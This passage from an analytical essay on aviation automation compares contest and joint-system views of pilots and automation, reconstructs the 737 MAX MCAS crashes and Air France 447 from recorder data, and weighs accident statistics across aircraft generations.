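Blaha reports no test of DOODA, M-OODA or CECA against data on how people decide, and cites reviews that found such models more alike than different. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, some pilots were slow to notice that the glide-path signal had been lost. If they had habitually compared events with a model of how the approach should unfold, as CECA describes, they should have noticed sooner. This evidence is indirect, but for now it suggests that CECA is better as advice to crews than as a description of what they do. A proper test might involve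 changing an autopilot's mode in a simulator without warning and recording what the crew checked next and how long they took to check it.

### The joint system of person and machine

An autopilot gains nothing from its pilot's confusion. Boyd wanted to cause panic and collapse in an enemy who was trying to do the same to him, and Richards limits the advice about operating inside an opponent's loop to such conflicts. Richards warns that these tactics may be irrelevant or may backfire where a third party, such as a customer or voter, decides the outcome. They suit a cockpit even less, because a crash destroys the autopilot along with the crew.

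*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that we should study how people and machines work together. Its four authors include Woods, who wrote about "strong, silent" automation. The paper objects to the phrase "autonomous system". A thermostat looks autonomous only because its task is so narrow, and even a member of the US Navy's special forces, whom most people would call highly autonomous, depends on a team and on the wider mission.

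They separate two things that the word "autonomy" runs together. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can look after itself, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. Trouble arises when the two don't match:

- A machine with more freedom than competence gets too much trust.
- A competent machine with little freedom goes to waste. NASA's early Mars rovers had abilities that the agency didn't fully trust, so a large team of engineers micromanaged them.
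- Even a machine with plenty of both can cause serious problems if the people working with it can't tell what it is doing.

None of this requires the machine to be anyone's opponent, and neither does the next step in their argument, which concerns what they call the substitution myth. Designers often assume that they can hand part of a job to a machine and leave the rest unchanged. In practice, the person acquires new work, such as setting goals for the machine and tracking its progress, and needs new skills and different feedback. An organisation may also use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. When operators then fall behind, the machine may seem too fast for them, although their managers set the pace.

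The Amsterdam crash supports this approach. The autothrottle and the autopilot were working against each other, and someone looking only for a contest between the crew and "the automation" would miss that.

Treating automation as an opponent and treating it as a team member call for opposite behaviour. Boyd advised fighters to act "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity" than their opponents. For Bradshaw and colleagues, a good team member, human or machine, is one whose actions the others can observe, understand and predict. By that standard, an aircraft system that followed Boyd's advice would be bad automation. A pilot who responded in kind, by moving the controls irregularly, would only make the aircraft harder to fly.

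### Contests that nobody intended

There is a good reply to this, which is that two controllers can be in conflict without either having any wish to win. Suppose that a pilot and an automatic system both move the same control surface, and that its position x is the sum of the pilot's contribution p and the machine's contribution m. The pilot's target position is a and the machine's is b. Each side keeps changing its contribution for as long as the surface is away from its target:

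dp/dt = c₁ · (a − x)

dm/dt = c₂ · (b − x)

The constants c₁ and c₂ measure how quickly each responds. Neither equation mentions the other side, so neither side is trying to beat anyone.

Now suppose the pilot's target is +5 degrees and the machine's is −5, both constants are 1 per second, and everything starts at zero. The surface is 5 degrees from each target, so the pilot adds 5 degrees per second, the machine subtracts the same amount, and the surface stays still until one of them reaches a limit. If the pilot can contribute at most 10 degrees and the machine at most 20, the pilot reaches the limit after two seconds. The machine keeps subtracting, and the surface settles at −5 degrees, the machine's target.

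If the pilot responds four times as quickly, the surface moves almost to +3 degrees within a second, but then the pilot reaches the limit and the surface still ends up at −5 degrees. The extra speed keeps the surface on the pilot's side of zero for less than a second and a half. If the pilot's limit is 25 degrees, the machine reaches its limit instead, and the surface eventually settles at +5 degrees even if the pilot is slow.

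This example omits the delays and other complications of real aircraft, and an aircraft may hit the ground before the eventual outcome occurs. Still, the example shows that asking who prevails can be useful even when one side is a few lines of software. Similarly, Rao thinks the OODA loop can model any situation in which intentions don't align, with or without a declared enemy.

An unplanned sequence of events can look like a stratagem. Richards describes a manoeuvre Boyd took from Sun Tzu, in which a commander first does what the enemy expects and then strikes with something unexpected. The autothrottle at Amsterdam also did what the crew expected and then something they did not, but there was no enemy, and the crew could not have deceived or demoralised the machine.

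Bradshaw and colleagues' approach allows for such conflicts, since they tell designers to look for clashing goals wherever people and machines share a function. They would presumably ask why anyone had let two controllers move the same surface without a way to settle which was in charge. If a firm pull on the controls always disconnected the automation, the contest in the example would end almost as soon as it began, and the limits of 10 and 20 degrees would hardly matter.

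The objections about circular stages, vagueness and missing delays apply only to the OODA loop. The equations for the shared control surface have no orientation or decision stage, and measurements on a real aircraft could disprove them. People who think automation wins by being faster can still argue from reaction times without using Boyd's diagram.

The joint-system objection applies to any contest model, including one in which the machine wins through strength. Such a model may correctly predict who prevails once a person and a machine are working against each other, but it doesn't explain how the conflict arose or why the person didn't know about it. The objection mostly doesn't affect the view that operators are unprepared to take over, because that view doesn't assume automation is an opponent.

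## Speed or authority: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In the 737 MAX crashes, pilots and software repeatedly moved the same control surface in opposite directions. Flight recorders logged this unintended contest second by second, so we can ask whether the software prevailed because it decided faster or because it had more authority over the control surface.

### What MCAS did

The tail of an airliner has a large movable surface, the horizontal stabilizer, with smaller hinged surfaces called elevators along its rear edge. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators. To avoid pulling constantly, they "trim" the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer. On a 737 they can do this with an electric motor, using thumb switches on the control column, or by hand, using a large wheel between the seats. The autopilot and other automatic functions drive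 the same motor. An indicator shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

The MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose higher when it is already high. According to *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous model, on which its certification was based. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it trimmed the nose down if the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too large.

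The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation of 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, it acted again, and it could do this any number of times. Curran, Kennings and Shin, in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, explain that Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees but raised the limit after tests at low speed, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. They add that Boeing didn't tell the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about the increase, and left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

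MCAS also changed what happened when a pilot pulled on the column. On the previous model, pulling back while the motor was trimming nose-down stopped the motor, whichever system had started it. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was trimming nose-down. *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, diagrams each aircraft's trim system as a set of states and the events that move it between them. Comparing the two diagrams shows that on the MAX, the same pull would stop the motor if the autopilot was trimming, but not if MCAS was. Nothing in the cockpit showed which system was trimming, so a pilot couldn't predict the result of pulling, even though the designers could.

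Pilots still had two ways to stop MCAS. Pressing the thumb switches interrupted it and moved the stabilizer back, but MCAS could restart five seconds after the pilot let go. A pair of cutout switches disconnected the stabilizer motor, which also disabled the thumb switches and left only the hand wheel for moving the stabilizer.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX, and their installation test did not reveal that it read about 21 degrees too high. That evening's crew had false stall warnings and repeated nose-down trim on the flight to Jakarta, but they used the cutout switches and landed safely. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' summary of the Indonesian investigation lists as a contributing factor that this crew did not log the continuous stall warning or their use of the runaway-stabilizer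 checklist. The next crew therefore had no record that the cutout switches had worked.

The Lion Air pilots took off from Jakarta the following morning. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of an approaching stall, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. An alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause. Boeing had intended this alert to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

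Just under two minutes after takeoff, the flaps were fully retracted and MCAS moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain had the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS, although he had no way of knowing that. Within three minutes the flaps were retracted again, with no discussion of it on the cockpit recording.

MCAS then activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, about once every 15 seconds. Each time, the captain interrupted it with the thumb switches after one to seven seconds and trimmed the nose back up. He never mentioned this to the first officer, who was looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then reading it. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the captain, with the column shaking in his hands, may not have been fully conscious of it himself.

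He then asked the first officer to take the controls. The aircraft was properly trimmed, with the stabilizer at 5.4 units, when the next activation began:

| MCAS began (UTC) | MCAS trimmed nose-down for | First officer trimmed nose-up for | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units after his correction |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two presses | 3.4 units after his correction |
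| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units after his correction |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units before his correction |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording ended | – | – |

By the end, he was pulling on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. The aircraft hit the sea less than 90 seconds after the handover, killing all 189 people on board.

The two pilots differed more in how long they trimmed than in how quickly they reacted. According to the recorded times, the captain took between four and five seconds on average to interrupt MCAS. The first officer interrupted two of the four activations he faced in two or three seconds and let the other two run their course. But the captain held the switches for about six seconds per activation, and the first officer for two and a half. Altogether, the captain applied roughly 120 seconds of nose-up trim against 96 seconds of nose-down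 trim from MCAS, while the first officer applied 10 seconds against 23.

Curran and colleagues think the captain handed over because he was too tired to go on. Barshi and colleagues allow for that kind of explanation, but point out that he may have wanted to prepare for the landing or work on the problem himself. Either way, he handed over a task that the first officer may not have known existed.

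### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second crash happened on 10 March 2019, six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The times below come from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after takeoff, the left sensor's reading begins to go wrong. It soon reaches 74.5 degrees, against about 15 on the right, and the captain's column starts to shake |
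| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt, but disconnects itself 32 seconds later |
| 05:40:00 | With the flaps now up, MCAS trims nose-down for 9 seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again. After about 6 seconds the captain interrupts it and trims for 9 seconds, back to 2.3 units |
| 05:40:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew use the cutout switches |
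| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabilizer doesn't move |
| 05:41:47 | The first officer tries to trim manually, and reports 9 seconds later that it isn't working |
| 05:43:11 | The crew have reconnected the motor, and make two short nose-up inputs |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for 5 seconds, to 1.0 unit |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends with the aircraft diving at more than 40 degrees and 500 knots |

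All 157 people on board died. The crew had disconnected MCAS within 38 seconds of its first movement, so for two and a half minutes it could not move the stabilizer. But the stabilizer was still 2.3 units below its position before MCAS first acted, and the crew had to hold the nose up by pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds.

Meanwhile, the engines stayed near takeoff power. The aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, and the faster it flew, the harder the air pressed on the stabilizer. The same bad sensor had stopped the autothrottle from receiving valid commands. The only sign was that its display kept showing "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1".

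During those minutes the nose swung between 7 degrees up and 2 degrees down. EAIB found that it rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. The swings therefore came from a lack of strength rather than a lack of time, although corrections that exceed the delay limit can produce similar swings.

### A race against the next activation

Curran and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, turned the struggle into a timing problem. Their pilot has to notice a false activation and then wind the stabilizer back with the hand wheel:

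time needed = sensing time + (stabilizer offset × 18 / turns per second)

Moving the stabilizer one degree takes 18 turns of the trim wheel. The pilot has to finish turning it before the aircraft reaches the ground or MCAS activates again, whichever comes first. The interval between activations is put at 11 seconds.

A full activation of 2.5 degrees takes 45 turns to undo, at 18 turns per degree. A pilot who began instantly would have to make those turns in 11 seconds, or 4.09 turns per second, which Curran and colleagues consider impractical for more than a few seconds. Missing the 11-second deadline once does little harm, but the uncorrected part adds to the next activation.

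In the paper's simulations, the pilot turns the wheel 3.5 times a second, usually after a 5-second delay. That leaves 6 seconds for 21 turns, which correct 1.17 degrees and leave 1.33 degrees uncorrected in each cycle. With no delay, the pilot makes 38.5 turns and corrects 2.14 degrees, which still leaves 0.36 degrees. These two remainders, like the rest of the table below, are calculated from the model's parameters and are not results reported in the paper.

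| MCAS movement | Interval | Pilot's delay | Left uncorrected in each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 degrees | 11 seconds | 5 seconds | 1.33 degrees |
| 2.5 degrees | 11 seconds | none | 0.36 degrees |
| 1.25 degrees | 11 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.08 degrees |
| 0.6 degrees | 11 seconds | 5 seconds | none |
| 2.5 degrees | 22 seconds | 5 seconds | none |

A pilot who reacted instantly would still lose control, but later, falling 4 degrees behind after 11 activations instead of the slower pilot's three. Halving the distance MCAS moves the stabilizer helps more than eliminating the pilot's delay. At Boeing's original limit of 0.6 degrees, the pilot could wait almost 8 seconds before responding and still finish the correction in time.

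The last row complicates this, because a longer interval also saves the pilot, as the speed view predicts. The outcome in the model depends on how fast each side can move the stabilizer, averaged over a cycle. MCAS manages 2.5 / 11, or 0.23 degrees per second, and the pilot 3.5 / 18, or 0.19. MCAS therefore moves the stabilizer faster, but this advantage doesn't come from deciding faster. If its computer had taken a thousand times as long over each calculation but still moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees every 11 seconds, the outcome would have been the same.

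### What the simulations found

Curran and colleagues then built a replica of MCAS from public sources and connected it to an open-source flight simulator. They checked the simulator on 225 takeoffs and 100 landings, and reproduced the Lion Air flight, closely matching its altitude. To find the limits of recovery, they fed false readings to the sensor or made the simulated pilot stall, and varied one quantity at a time until the aircraft crashed.

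When a false reading lasted 50 seconds, the pilot had to react within 2.80 seconds to save the aircraft. FAA guidance allows a pilot 3 seconds to respond, and according to Curran and colleagues, an FAA handbook treats 4 seconds as common. A pilot who took 5 seconds could save the aircraft only if the fault lasted less than about 40 seconds. If the fault lasted long enough, the aircraft crashed however fast the pilot reacted, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

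The simulations also included real stalls, in which MCAS correctly pushes the nose down after the pilot has mistakenly raised it. Once the simulated pilot had pulled the nose up to 50 degrees, he had 5.63 seconds to begin recovering with the original MCAS, but only 3.91 seconds with Boeing's later redesign, which intervenes only once.

Reaction time clearly matters in these simulations. Curran and colleagues report that, with the original MCAS, how fast the pilot turned the wheel made no difference. This is odd because turning speed is half of their timing formula. They may have found no effect because they tried only rates up to 4 turns a second, and keeping up required 4.09.

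### Checking the model against the flights

The simulated pilot follows a script, with a fixed delay and a constant turning speed, and never gets distracted or changes plan. The replica of MCAS may differ from Boeing's software, which the researchers couldn't inspect. A bigger problem is that the simulated pilot trims only with the hand wheel, which nobody on either flight used to counter MCAS. The Lion Air pilots used the electric switches. The Ethiopian first officer tried the wheel only after the crew had disconnected MCAS, so he didn't have to finish before it activated again. Curran and colleagues acknowledge that aerodynamic forces eventually jammed the wheel, and a faster pilot couldn't have turned it either.

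The paper also wrongly claims that the original design had no switch for cutting off MCAS's control of the stabilizer. The cutout switches did this on the flight from Denpasar and again on the Ethiopian flight, where the third MCAS command had no effect.

The model's main result depends on the 11-second interval, which is also doubtful because the official data don't support it. Barshi and colleagues give a pause of 5 seconds, and in both flights' recorder data, MCAS restarted about 5 seconds after a pilot released the switches. If nobody interfered, a full activation and its pause would take about 14.3 seconds. Winding 45 turns in that time requires only 3.2 turns a second, so the model's pilot could just keep up by starting within 1.4 seconds. But if the pilot can wind only during the pause, because the motor is turning the wheel the other way for the rest of the time, about 1.5 degrees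 remain uncorrected in every cycle.

With the flaps up, the electric trim motor ran more slowly for the pilots than for MCAS. In one exchange on the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved the stabilizer 1.5 degrees in 6 seconds, and the captain moved it back 1.6 degrees in 8 seconds, or about 0.25 degrees per second against 0.20. The slower speed did not by itself prevent the captain from countering MCAS, since he reversed the whole movement.

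But MCAS couldn't move the stabilizer while a pilot was pressing the switches, or for 5 seconds afterwards, so the pilot could take as long as necessary to undo its last movement. Undoing a full 2.5 degrees took about 12.5 seconds of continuous pressing. The Lion Air captain survived 21 activations this way with a persistent sensor fault, although the simulated pilot couldn't recover after the third. The finding that a long enough fault dooms the aircraft applies to pilots who use only the wheel.

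The Ethiopian captain had the same means of recovery. When he released the switches at 05:40:37, the stabilizer was at 2.3 units, and pressing them for about 12 more seconds would have returned it to 4.6. He stopped just after the ground-proximity alerts ended, and he may have taken this as a sign that he had done enough. He had a second opportunity later, when the motor was reconnected, but the crew made only two brief inputs before MCAS restarted.

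### Why the crews did not recognise a runaway stabilizer

Boeing expected pilots to treat any MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar emergency in which the trim motor won't stop. The checklist for a runaway stabilizer leads to the cutout switches. Its first five steps are "memory items", which pilots learn by heart because there may be no time to look them up.

Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues argue in *The Skill Assumption* that the crews probably did know those steps but lacked a recognisable signal to begin them. The checklist applies when uncommanded trim movement "occurs continuously", but MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts with pauses between them. All 737s have an automatic speed trim system that also trims in bursts during manual flight, so pilots were used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself.

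In an old-fashioned trim runaway, a switch sticks and the trim keeps moving in the direction the pilot has just chosen. MCAS instead trimmed nose-down after the pilot had trimmed nose-up. It also activated during other alarms, including a stall warning and conflicting airspeeds, each with its own checklist.

Van Paassen and colleagues base their argument on a distinction drawn by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar pattern triggers a learned response almost at once. Without a familiar pattern, people have to reason from what they know, which is slow and unreliable under pressure. One of the researchers had watched recordings of test pilots whose aircraft often had a runaway trim. The pilots recognised it instantly and pulled the right circuit breaker. MAX pilots had learned about the new model on a tablet computer, so they had never experienced the pattern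 they needed to recognise.

This explains the Lion Air flight well. On the previous evening's flight, a third pilot in the observer's seat, who didn't have to fly or talk to controllers, identified the trim as the main threat. The argument fits the Ethiopian crew less well. Their first officer suggested the cutout switches after only two activations, presumably because pilots had learned about MCAS since the first crash. Once they knew what to look for, the crew could recognise the problem despite the bursts and alarms, but they had difficulty with what to do next.

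### Should trained crews have coped?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, thought the Ethiopian crew could have saved the aircraft. EAIB attributed the crash to MCAS alone. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs resulting from a false sensor reading. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB wanted to add that the crew used the electric trim inadequately and failed to manage the engines' thrust. It believed existing procedures would have been enough. When EAIB left these comments out of its final report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

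The two agencies also disagreed about what the crew could have known. The NTSB said it was misleading to claim that crews lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent information to every operator four months before the crash. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, complained that the investigators hadn't explored why the crew failed to act effectively.

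The Lion Air crew has faced similar criticism. Indonesian investigators faulted their manual flying, use of checklists and communication, and noted that the same weaknesses had appeared in training. These findings give some support to the view that operators lose control because they are unprepared to take over, although these pilots had flown by hand from the start.

The recorded trim speeds support the NTSB's view that both aircraft were recoverable for some time after MCAS first acted. But a designer needs to know how often ordinary crews will recover, and the NTSB's earlier work is less favourable to Boeing. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) examined what Boeing and the FAA had assumed about pilots when they assessed MCAS. FAA guidance let manufacturers rely on a prompt pilot response without clearly telling them to consider several alarms at once. The board's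 chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as the aircraft's design assumed (quoted in AIN, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

Boeing's assessment had allowed three seconds for pilots to respond. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports the finding that both Lion Air crews took about eight. Boeing had also reasoned that pulling on the column would be enough to counter MCAS, but in a later simulator test, the column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

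Three crews faced these false activations. One landed with the help of a third pilot, and the other two crashed. That sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but two crashes in three cases is a terrible record for a design that relied on pilots to respond correctly within seconds. The Ethiopian crew did make mistakes, but a safety assessment should expect such mistakes from pilots who are pulling back with 90 pounds of force while a stall warning shakes one of their control columns.

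### The redesign

The FAA responded to the first crash with an emergency directive and to the second with an order prohibiting flights, as FAA (2022) recounts. Boeing then changed MCAS in three main ways:

- It compares both sensors, and doesn't activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates once for each high reading, and can't act again until the reading has returned to normal.
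- It can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots are unable to counter it by pulling on the column.

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, describe the first two changes as extra conditions. The old MCAS checked three things: a high angle of attack, retracted flaps and a disconnected autopilot. The new one also checks that the sensors agree and that it hasn't already acted. They observe that a person watching the original sensor would have reached the right conclusion without either check. An aircraft that has apparently been stalling since takeoff, yet keeps accelerating and climbing, has a broken sensor.

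In Curran and colleagues' simulations, Boeing's new version survived every fault in a single sensor. But they object that two sensors could fail in the same way, and that Boeing has merely transferred final authority from the software to the pilot, who may also be wrong. They propose a version that estimates the angle of attack from other instruments, ignores any sensor that disagrees with the estimate, and can activate repeatedly. In simulation, it coped with the sensor faults and restored the 5.63 seconds for recovering from a stall.

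The lost 1.7 seconds are a real drawback only if MCAS exists to rescue pilots from stalls, as Curran and colleagues believe. If Boeing wanted it only to make the MAX handle like its predecessor, as Barshi and colleagues say, the comparison matters much less. Airline pilots also rarely pull the nose up to 50 degrees. The case for the new design holds either way, because the failure of a single sensor had already caused each of the two crashes.

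### Speed, authority and knowledge

MCAS's decision speed explains very little about the crashes. Two Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond to the same fault on the same aircraft, and one of them landed. On the second flight, which crashed, the captain kept control for more than five minutes, although he often responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed. MCAS also waited five seconds after each pilot correction, which gave an alert pilot time to think. The crews in both crashes did eventually run out of time, but only after the stabilizer had moved so far that the column could no longer hold the nose up.

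Authority explains more of what happened than speed does. MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer, which is more powerful than the elevators controlled by the column, and could do so repeatedly based on a single sensor. Every misunderstanding in the cockpit therefore became dangerous within a few activations. If MCAS had been limited to a single movement of 0.6 degrees, the same misunderstandings might have led only to an entry in the maintenance log.

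Yet the pilots could override MCAS with their thumb switches, so its power over the trim doesn't fully explain the crashes. To override it effectively, a pilot had to know that the nose-down trim would keep returning and that he had to correct it completely each time. The Lion Air captain acted as if he knew this, but his first officer did not. The captain hadn't told him, and the displays didn't show it.

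Knowing how to switch MCAS off wasn't enough either. The Ethiopian crew did know, but the cutout switches that stopped MCAS also disconnected the electric trim they needed to undo what it had already done. They couldn't move the manual trim wheel, and they could only restore the electric trim by reconnecting MCAS too.

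## Whether more automation means more loss of control: the accident record

MCAS kept moving the stabilizer after the pilots had tried to stop it. On Air France flight 447, in 2009, the automation disconnected itself and left two surprised copilots to fly by hand. Critics of automation cite both kinds of accident. But we can't tell from accounts of crashes whether automation makes them more common, because those accounts leave out the flights on which automation prevented a crash.

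### Air France flight 447

An Airbus A330 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. More than three and a half hours later, it was cruising at 35,000 feet in an area of tropical storms. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the less experienced of the two copilots was flying. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what happened next from the flight recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

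Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed measurements no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls switched to a backup mode that doesn't prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot who is flying takes over and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
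| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. He soon asks his colleague several times to descend |
| 02:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The copilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again |
| About 02:11:06 | The three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
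| About 02:12:17 | The copilot flying pushes the nose down, and the stall warning starts again |
| 02:14:28 | The recording ends |

At first the pilots needed to do very little. *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) describes a later simulation in which the aircraft, without the copilot's inputs, rolled slowly to the right but held its altitude. On the actual flight, the copilot pushed the stick almost from stop to stop, and the aircraft rolled left and right ten times in 30 seconds.

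In the equation for late corrections, a steady swing lasts four times as long as the delay, so three-second swings would correspond to a delay of about three-quarters of a second, including the aircraft's response time. The pilot was correcting too strongly for that delay, as Bainbridge would expect of someone out of practice, though his reactions weren't slow. He also kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while its speed fell by about 90 knots.

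The stall warning then became misleading. It depends on the angle of attack, and the computers reject that measurement when the measured speed is below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. Nobody knows how he interpreted this, but a pilot who went by the sound alone would have concluded that pushing was a mistake. Neither copilot mentioned the warning, although it had once sounded for 54 seconds without a break.

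The speed view explains little here. The automation was no longer flying the aircraft, so the pilots were not competing with a faster system, and they had more than four minutes to respond. The BEA found that the control surfaces moved in line with the pilots' inputs throughout, so no machine was overriding them.

The accident fits the view that automation leaves operators unprepared, though inattention wasn't the problem. The copilots changed course to avoid bad weather two minutes before the airspeed readings failed, and they noticed the failure within about ten seconds. But neither had been trained to fly by hand or use the unreliable airspeed procedure at high altitude, and neither called for that procedure.

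Poor feedback also contributed. The screen that lists faults never displayed a clear message that the speed readings disagreed, and the cockpit had no angle-of-attack display. The flight director's guidance bars vanished and reappeared several times, and the BEA thought they might have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate. On an Airbus, moving one pilot's sidestick doesn't move the other's, so the second copilot couldn't see that his colleague was still pulling back.

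### An organization that forgets how to cope

Oliver and colleagues, from the University of Edinburgh Business School, look at the airline and the industry as well as the cockpit. They describe every organization as having limits to what it can reliably do, some set by its own skills and attention and others by outside factors such as the physics of flight.

Envelope protection, a form of cockpit automation, stops pilots from flying near the edge of what the aircraft can do. This keeps them safe, but they never learn what flying there is like. When the protection disappeared on Air France flight 447, the copilots were in conditions that the system had always kept them away from. Safety researchers call this the paradox of almost totally safe systems, in which the measures that prevent ordinary failures can leave people less able to deal with unusual ones.

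Small decisions had also weakened the crew before anything failed. The captain took his break just before the storm and gave no clear instructions about it. He left the junior copilot flying, while the senior copilot sat in the captain's seat and acted more like the leader.

This extends Bainbridge's argument from the operator to the employer, and it explains how a well-regarded airline could have a crew so badly prepared for one fault. But Oliver and colleagues studied a single flight that they knew had ended in disaster. The casual handover on flight 447 looks ominous, but we don't know how many equally casual handovers were followed by a normal landing.

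### What a list of automation accidents can show

Collecting more accidents doesn't remove this difficulty. Gawron reviewed research on automation accidents and tabulated 26 accidents and incidents from a 1996 FAA report and the agency's collection of lessons from crashes. All but two happened between 1972 and 1996, and the table doesn't include Air France 447 or the Turkish Airlines crash at Amsterdam.

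At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected go-around mode and later engaged the autopilot. The pilots pushed the nose down to stay on the glide path while the autopilot trimmed it up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Over the Pacific in 1985, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 compensated for a failed engine until it reached the limits of its control. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft went into a steep dive, from which he recovered. Two years before that incident, Bainbridge had warned that automation can hide a problem in this way.

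A later classification of the 26 cases found that 58% involved operators who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness, 36% involved difficulty interacting with the automation, and 27% involved confusion about what it was doing. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases had several problems. They also look more precise than they are, since 58% is only 15 cases and 27% is seven. The 36% doesn't match any whole number of cases, and the closest is nine, which is 35%.

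The table shows that experienced crews run into the problems that researchers found in the laboratory. This is useful to know, because most experiments on the lumberjack effect used students. But the FAA chose these cases because they involved automation or similar design issues, so they can't show whether automation makes accidents more or less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two fleets each make ten million flights:

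| Fleet | Accidents involving automation | Other accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older aircraft | 0 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Automated aircraft | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |

The automated fleet had 25 fewer accidents, but a list of automation accidents would contain ten cases, all from that fleet, and a reader might conclude that automation was dangerous. The 58% has the same weakness, because it is a share of the cases listed and a different list would give a different share.

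Voluntary reports from pilots are also incomplete. The FAA team found a lack of mode awareness in only 6% of the reports it studied, but thought the figure might be too low because pilots can't easily report something they were unaware of.

### The record of the airline fleet

We need to count flights as well as crashes to find out whether automation raises the risk. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) does this for nearly all large passenger and cargo jets since 1958 and sorts them into four generations. Generation 3 jets already had computer displays and flight management computers. Generation 4, which began with the A320 in 1988, added computer-controlled flight surfaces ("fly-by-wire") and envelope protection.

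According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91% lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. Generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no fatal accident of this kind in the last ten years. Air France 447 was a generation 4 aircraft, but it crashed too long ago to count in the ten-year average. The 737 MAX lacks full envelope protection, so its crashes can't count against generation 4.

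A period without accidents can occur even when the risk is above zero. If the chance of an accident on each flight is p, the chance of n flights without one is roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so p could plausibly be as high as 3/n. If half of the 293 million flights took place in the last decade, the true rate could still be as high as one fatal loss of control in about 49 million flights.

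The advantage is smaller when all fatal accidents are counted, including those, such as runway collisions, that automation for preventing stalls can do little about. Generation 4 aircraft averaged 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over ten years, while the average for generation 3 was between 0.12 and 0.14 in the two most recent annual calculations.

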